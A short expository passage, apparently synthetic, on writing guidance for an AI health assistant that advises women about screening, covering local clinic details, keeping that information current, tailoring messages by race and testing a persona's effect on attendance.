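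A good model might discuss radiation and working hours under any of these instructions, since the woman mentioned both. The guidance makes this more reliable and adds local facts the model would otherwise lack, such as the Saturday clinic. It can also cover problems she hasn't thought to mention. If women in the area have often waited weeks for their results, they can ask the designers to include a phone number for anyone who hasn't heard back. But someone has to keep this information up to date, or the assistant will send women to a clinic that has closed.

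The guidance could also combine these instructions, so that if a user says she is Black, the model mentions Black women's higher death rate and immediately follows it with what she can do. A clinic that compares attendance with and without a persona could use this guidance for both groups, so that any difference comes from the persona and not from better information.
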